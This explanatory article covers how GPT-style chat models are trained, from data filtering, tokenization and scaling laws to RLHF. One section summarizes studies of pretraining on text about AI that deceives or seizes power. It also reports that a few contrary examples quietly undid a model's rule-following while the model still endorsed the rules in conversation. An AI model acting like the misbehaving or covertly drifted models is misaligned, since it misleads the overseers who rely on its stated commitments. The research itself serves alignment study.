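# How GPT-style chat models are trained, from pretraining to human feedback, and the social effects early surveys attributed to them

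## What a chat model is and the order in which it is trained

A GPT-style chat model is a computer program that answers written requests by producing text one small piece at a time. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the name of a series of language models that OpenAI began in 2018. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public. Developers first train the model to predict text, using far more writing than anyone could read, and then train it on much less material to respond in ways people find useful. The later training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgments of which answer is better into a score and adjusts the model to raise that score.

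### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first of OpenAI's instruction-following systems, has 175 billion parameters.

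Suppose the training text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, its loss (the measure of error) would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22. A gradient step calculates small changes to all the parameters that would lower the loss on a batch of text, then makes those changes. Training repeats this step many times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which comes to well over 600,000 steps.

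The network is usually a decoder-only transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers in which each token's internal representation takes in information from other tokens, in proportions the network learns. "Decoder-only" means that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network cannot use a token to predict that same token.

Pretraining, the long first stage, does not reward answering a question. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a set of models called InstructGPT, attributes this to the difference between predicting web text and performing a task. In one of its examples, the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity,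 the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. That is a sensible prediction, since a line like the prompt could easily belong to a list of assignments on the web. InstructGPT began telling the story of people going to the moon.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the full account of InstructGPT, gives similar examples. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. So GPT-3 could often do what was asked, but a plain request did not reliably get it to do so.

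### The stages

The table compares the training pipelines of InstructGPT and Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each stage starts with the parameters from the previous stage, except that the reward model is a separate network.

| Stage | Data | Training signal | InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think 32B, from Ettinger and colleagues |
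|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | The next token | GPT-3, reused | Mix of 5.9 trillion tokens; run stopped at 5.5 trillion |
| Midtraining | Selected text, mathematics, code, questions with answers | The next token | None | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs that the team then merged |
| Long-context extension | Long documents plus midtraining data | The next token | None | 100 billion tokens (50 billion for the 7B model) |
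| Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Requests with good responses | The tokens of the good response | About 13,000 prompts | About 2.25 million examples |
| Reward model | Responses that people ranked | Which response the person preferred | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses each | None |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse response | The contrast within the pair | None | 200,000 pairs |
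| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | A score for the model's own response | About 31,000 prompts, scored by the reward model | About 105,000 prompts, scored by programs or a judge model |

Two of the rows with no InstructGPT entry, midtraining and the long-context stage, are extra training of the base model. Midtraining concentrates on skills that later stages build on. The long-context stage increases the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000 in Olmo 3. DPO uses preferences directly, without a reward model. In the last stage, a program now checks the results for mathematics, code and precise instructions, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The label fits Olmo 3 only loosely, because a second language model grades the responses to ordinary chat prompts.

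Other developers divide training into different stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that starts from another group's public base model and adds eight stages. Instruction tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of training in tool use, and finally RLHF.

People also do less of the work than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses for InstructGPT. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response in each DPO pair from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a much weaker model of the same family. No person chose between them. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation.

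In 2022 OpenAI suggested that these later stages mostly "unlock" what the base model can already do, since they used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Published figures support the claim about compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a day) for GPT-3, 4.9 for instruction tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, so the two later runs together used 1.8% as much compute as the first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is also consistent with the suggestion, since it found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF.

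That description fits newer reasoning models less well. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors. Based on their figures for machines and days, this extension used about 11% as much processor time as training the base model. They also found that preference training let the model solve competition problems it previously couldn't solve even with repeated attempts, which suggests that the training did more than unlock existing abilities.

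### Policy, reward and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response y given a prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response. In InstructGPT's training, an episode ends once the policy has written one response to a prompt and the reward model has scored it.

A policy in pursuit of a high score can drift a long way from sensible text, so developers often measure how far it has moved from a fixed copy, the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference model's, it is

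KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, the same final policy would have a divergence of 3.82, about ten times as much. The divergence is largest when the policy favors responses the reference model almost never gave. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the first case gives 0.511 instead of 0.368.

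The KL penalty subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient called beta, from the reward. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that keeps those probabilities has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. If it raises the probability of A to 0.9, the total becomes 0.9 − 0.368 × beta. That is 0.863 when beta is 0.1, which is an improvement, but 0.164 when beta is 2, so the policy would do better to match the reference model.

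A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the divergence from the responses the policy generates. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token, with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and report that training stayed stable, so it is a common safeguard but not a defining part of the method.

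### Where the method came from

Chat models combine two lines of research, one of which is the GPT series. GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters and needed separate fine-tuning for each task. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion and could attempt some tasks from a prompt alone. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 300 billion tokens and could often do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI had good reason to keep enlarging the models because loss fell predictably with scale.

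The other line of work began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behavior and asked which was better. They fitted a model to the choices and used its output as the reward. This made it possible to train behavior that a person can recognize but cannot easily write a formula for, such as good writing. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, training them to continue a text in a given style and to summarize. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues developed the work on summaries further in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020).

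Ouyang and colleagues took most of their procedure from these two language projects, including the reward-model training method and the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they changed the range of tasks. Their prompts came mainly from customers who were trying out OpenAI's models. Open-ended generation made up 46% of the prompts in the comparison data, while summarization, until then the main task for testing the method, made up only 4%.

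OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had recast as dialogue. For the comparisons, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3, and went through the cycle several times.

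### What developers disclose

InstructGPT remains the OpenAI chat system with the fullest public description. The paper gives the number of prompts, the formulas, the amount of compute and how OpenAI chose its labelers. However, OpenAI said in a footnote to the InstructGPT announcement that its customers were using versions trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. The ChatGPT announcement describes the method in two paragraphs and gives no quantities. For GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed next-token pretraining followed by RLHF but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

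The EU's AI Act has since led to slightly more disclosure. It obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the three options on the form. It lists web crawls, material from partners, conversations from users whose settings allow it, tasks written by professionals, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models. It does not give the parameter count, computing cost or sequence of training stages. Such summaries often lack detail. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 of them, reports vague and incomplete information.

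OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions changes to both the pretraining data and the grading of responses during reinforcement learning, so training evidently still begins with pretraining and ends with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also called Astra its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

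The wider trend has been toward less disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Part of the drop in the average may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many of its criteria and added companies. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about how it was made. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release theirs, and they averaged only 30.

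Detailed knowledge of current practice therefore comes mostly from the few groups that publish their full training method, and Chang and colleagues complain that such reports are rare even for open models. These groups work on a smaller scale than the leading companies. Their reports are good evidence of what each stage does and how it can fail, but much weaker evidence of the exact mixture in a commercial model.

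## Collecting and filtering text for pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers throw away most of what they collect. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 9.7 billion left, about 4%. These cuts affect what a model knows, which languages it handles well and which social biases it picks up. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of text can also affect how a model behaves.

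### From web pages to usable text

A crawler saves each page as HTML, with menus, advertisements and code mixed in with the text. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but it still contains much of the menu text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained models on that version and on text they extracted from the HTML themselves. The models trained on their own extraction were clearly better.

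The team that built FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, tested most steps in the same way. For each choice, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data, two on each version, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. The filter tests used about 28 billion tokens per model.

After extraction, a small classifier predicts the language of each page. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, and the Olmo 3 team also kept only English. Simple rules then remove spam, adult sites, very short pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. For Olmo 3, language detection and these rules together removed 84.6% of the documents.

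Some of the rules are crude, such as one from an older dataset called C4 that deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. In the FineWeb tests, this rule raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, more than any other single C4 rule, but it deleted about 30% of the tokens. The remaining C4 rules together raised scores further and deleted only about 7%. The FineWeb team also designed its own filters, which beat the punctuation rule while removing less text.

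A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles examples the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues mostly used chatbot conversations and answers to questions, so "quality" there partly means looking like a helpful answer. In *Fasttext vs BERT*, a comparison from the open Marin project, 1.4-billion-parameter models generally did best when trained on pages chosen by BERT, a small transformer, rather than by a simpler classifier based on words and word pairs. Both classifiers learned from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers also use to test language models, so this kind of filtering comes close to teaching to the test.

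### Removing duplicates

Exact copies made up 67% of Olmo 3's web documents after the rule-based filters. A program can find them by comparing a short fingerprint of each page. Near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, need a method like MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of words, uses many hash functions to turn each sequence into numbers, and records the smallest number each function produces for the page. The probability that two pages have the same recorded number for a given function equals the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either page.

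Penedo and colleagues used 112 functions in 14 groups of 8, and counted two pages as duplicates if all 8 values matched in at least one group. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and more than 99.9% when s is 0.9.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always help. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 of its Common Crawl snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were barely better than before. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that was kept produced a worse model than the 90% that was removed. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online, appear again in later crawls, and get removed as duplicates. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked better.

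Ettinger and colleagues also regard duplication as a weak sign of quality, but they drew a different conclusion. They removed duplicates across the whole collection, including repeated passages within pages, and then repeated the best pages.

### Choosing the mixture

To decide how much of each kind of text to use, the Olmo 3 team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures. For each task, the team fitted a regression that predicted performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. This mixture favored science, mathematics and software. When the team tested the web portion on 1-billion-parameter models, average performance improved, but performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks.

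The table compares the outcome with GPT-3's mixture from 2020. GPT-3's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Dolma 3, used for Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | About 500 billion tokens | 9.31 trillion tokens |
| Final mixture | 300 billion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| General web pages | 60%, plus 22% from pages linked on Reddit | 76.1% |
| Books | 16% | No separate source of ordinary books |
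| Academic PDFs | None listed | 13.6% |
| Code | No separate source | 6.9% |
| Mathematics | No separate source | 2.6% web pages, 0.9% arXiv papers |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 0.04%, including Wikibooks |

OpenAI gave extra weight to sources it trusted. GPT-3's training went through its Wikipedia text more than three times on average but covered less than half of its filtered crawl. Dolma 3 also repeats text, with about three copies of the code pool and four and a half of the mathematical web pages. It repeats web pages according to their quality score, up to seven times for the best, and drops the worst. In experiments that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, Ettinger and colleagues got better results by repeating the top 5% than by using the top quarter once. They capped repetition because its benefit falls quickly after a handful of copies.

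Developers now also use other models to write training text. The Olmo team kept exercises and sample conversations out of the main run, but more than half of its midtraining mixture is synthetic. In short training runs, including web mathematics rewritten by a model raised scores by 27 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But of the synthetic collections the team tried from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, only the question-and-answer pairs were worth using. The rest did worse than ordinary web pages.

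### Removing test questions

If benchmark questions are in the training text, a model can score well by memorizing them. Developers therefore search the text for long word sequences that match test questions. The Olmo 3 team focused on the midtraining and long-context stages, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end of training. The team found complete test sets, some of them in Flan, a popular instruction dataset built partly from benchmarks. An early version of the search tool missed one benchmark because of a processing error.

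To measure the effect, the team midtrained the same model with and without the leaked material. Scores on several reading and mathematics tests were substantially higher with the leak. Some of that difference came from legitimate practice examples that the cleanup also removed, including more than 60,000 for one reading test. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model did better on it without the leak, apparently because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. A high score alone doesn't show whether a test leaked.

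### Turning text into tokens

The usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. Take a tiny corpus of four words, "low lower lowest lot", and ignore the spaces:

| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w / l o w e r / l o w e s t / l o t | 17 |
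| 1 | l + o | 4 | lo w / lo w e r / lo w e s t / lo t | 13 |
| 2 | lo + w | 3 | low / low e r / low e s t / lo t | 10 |
| 3 | low + e | 2 | low / lowe r / lowe s t / lo t | 8 |

The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text, so it splits "slower" into "s", "lowe" and "r". The method considers only frequency, so "lowe" became a piece even though it means nothing in English. GPT-3's tokenizer started from the 256 possible bytes and added 50,000 merges.

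The tokenizer learns few merges for languages that are rare in the corpus. A Hindi letter takes three bytes, so a ten-letter Hindi word could need 30 tokens where a common English word needs one. The user then pays more for the same content and fits less of it into the model's context. The model also trains on less text in these languages. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English by word count. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows the effect in a better model, which answered 85.5% of exam questions correctly in English and 62% when the same questions were translated into Telugu. Running the same test in several languages is still a good way to find the problem.

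### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also remove text to stop a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In one version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models kept their general abilities, but on questions about the removed material they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

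The filtering was meant to protect models whose parameters anyone can download. Such a model may refuse a dangerous request, but further training can usually undo that within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology. However, they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, and no defense in the study worked against retraining combined with such a prompt.

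*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why filtered models were slow to recover the removed knowledge. When some of the unfiltered model's attention parameters were rewritten without changing its outputs, it recovered the knowledge more slowly than the filtered model. Slow recovery may therefore partly reflect how the parameters are arranged, and it doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

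Removing whole documents also wastes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With tokens removed, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. Both methods worked better as the models grew, though even the largest was tiny by current standards. The team could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, although some earlier work on toxic text had suggested that a model needs to know a subject to refuse it properly.

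### Changing what the corpus says about AI

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. They asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving option in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misbehaving option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered that rate to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the total, lowered the rate to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, but the increase disappeared on questions from sources the documents hadn't covered.

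The benefit persisted after instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples had a rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. However, these results came from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and many of the scenarios closely resembled the added documents.

Larger models have shown weaker effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents and then training it to reason. On the multiple-choice questions, a smaller difference remained between the effects of good and bad examples. In realistic chats, their effects did not differ consistently, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind differed reliably from using no extra documents.

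*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how easily later training could undo the effect. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing a dispatcher who assigns ships according to a charter of rules, even when that costs more. They then trained the models on examples where following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it wouldn't have noticed the change.

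There is therefore a stronger case for removing knowledge from the corpus than for using the corpus to shape behavior, because a model needs a lot of new text to learn a missing fact, but a few contrary examples can override a tendency it has learned.

### Copyright and memorized passages

Whether developers may train on copyrighted text without permission depends on the country and the facts of the case. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the case. Two days after the June ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown harm to the market for their books, but he added that training without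 permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Earlier that year a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defense from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorized. These trial-court rulings don't bind other courts.

Memorization is easiest to see when a model continues a passage word for word from its opening. That rarely happens by accident. If a model gave each correct next token a probability of 0.5, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row less than once in a hundred trillion tries. At 0.99 per token, it would do so about 60% of the time. A model is more likely to reach such high probabilities on text that appears many times in the corpus, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

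Without such a continuation, it is hard to tell from outside whether a model trained on a particular text. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 detection methods on the Olmo 2 models, whose training text is public. They compared passages from that text with closely matched passages that weren't in it. The best methods ranked the training passage above the matched one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect, while results on ordinary pretraining text were close to guessing. An author who suspects that a company used a book, or a researcher who suspects that a test leaked into the training text, usually needs access to the corpus to be sure.

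## Setting the size and running the pretraining

Once the corpus is ready, the developer chooses how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens to train it on. A large run costs too much to repeat, so developers usually base the choice on experiments with much smaller models. Pretraining loss falls smoothly enough with scale that they can use small runs to predict the loss of a large one.

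### The loss

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A correct token with a probability of 0.25 costs −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39. One with a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11, and one with 0.01 costs 4.61. The average over these three tokens is 2.03, and most of it comes from the one bad guess. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from.

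A model can lower its loss by learning grammar and facts, although neither appears in the formula. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects will give "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The train left at 3:40 and took 50 minutes, so it arrived at", a model that can add times will give the right answer a higher probability than one that has only learned that a time comes next. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, list grammar, semantics and broad world knowledge among the things models acquire this way. The loss depends only on the probability given to the actual next token, so a memorized phrase lowers it just as much as a correct calculation.

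### Counting the operations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple rule for the cost of training. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about

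C = 6 × N × D

operations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³, which matches OpenAI's own figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The rule ignores the part of attention's cost that grows with the length of the context. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. The same compute budget could have trained a smaller model on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and C is 120N², so N is the square root of 3.15 × 10²³ / 120, or about 51 billion parameters, and D is about 1 trillion tokens.

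### Two scaling laws

When OpenAI chose GPT-3's size and amount of training data, the best evidence favored large models. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws. With plenty of data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network mattered little. They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of data only to C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as many tokens.

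Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer from more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The loss was high for small models, which had too few parameters, and for large ones, which saw too little text, with a clear minimum in between. As the budget grew, the best size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate. They also fitted a formula to their results:

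L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model capacity-limited if it has too few parameters for its data and data-limited if it has too little data for its parameters.

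The DeepMind team's original constants for this formula were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

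With these values, a model with GPT-3's size and data has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132, or about 2.009. The 51-billion-parameter alternative has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.091 + 0.084, or 1.992. These aren't GPT-3's real losses, because the constants depend on the text and tokenizer, but they show that GPT-3 was data-limited. The difference is small, but training at 20 tokens per parameter would have reached GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of its compute.

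Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used about as much compute as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes), so the new ratio of parameters to tokens may not account for the whole improvement.

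### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 runs to test this, reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time. The table shows their results on a large web dataset. The exponent is the a in N ∝ C^a, where 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

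| Setup, with each correction kept in the rows below unless noted | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

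The final layer turns the network's internal representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models but by up to 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than the ideal length of the entire run for some small models, so they needed extra data to get past it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

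DeepMind had suspected that learning-rate decay caused the disagreement, but it made little difference. The raw exponent in the 2020 study was 0.88, and the published 0.73 included a correction for batch size applied afterward. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced much of the disagreement to differences in what the two teams counted as parameters and compute.

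The ratio of 20 has held up fairly well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on another dataset, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original guidance after varying the analysis. But the ratio isn't fixed, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions.

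The formula is also least accurate for models trained on far more or far less data than usual. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the formula's size and data terms to a power k, so that the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. On their own runs at Meta, this cut the average error for the largest models, which they had left out of the fit, from 5.2% to 0.7%. The best ratio rose with compute on that set of runs but fell on another, so a developer with a new corpus has to measure it again.

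### Why developers train small models for longer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that twenty tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer also has to run the model after training. Each token the model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model needs less computation every time someone uses it. This saving matters more for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

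Olmo 3 used far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter, and its 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion, or about 850 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, training the larger model took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times GPT-3's total. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a 94-billion-parameter model on 1.9 trillion tokens.

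The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.958 for this 94-billion-parameter model and 1.970 for the one with 32 billion. The smaller model's loss is only 0.6% higher, and generating each token takes 64 billion operations instead of 188 billion. The formula can be wrong by several percent at such unbalanced ratios of training tokens to parameters, so the exact difference in loss is uncertain.

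### A pretraining run

The learning rate sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues raised it to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then lowered it along half of a cosine wave, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the end. They planned to finish at a tenth of the peak after 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, when the rate was 0.000062. The 7-billion-parameter model had a peak rate of 0.0003 and batches of 4 million tokens, half the size of the larger model's.

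The loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes it suddenly jumps, which developers call a loss spike. Many spikes disappear on their own with further training. If one doesn't, developers typically go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the spike and continue with different batches or a lower learning rate. They also cap the size of the gradients to make spikes less likely.

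Checkpoints also let a run continue after hardware fails. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and then 35 days on 1,024. At the full speed the team reports, it would have needed about 80% of that processor time. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems took up the rest.

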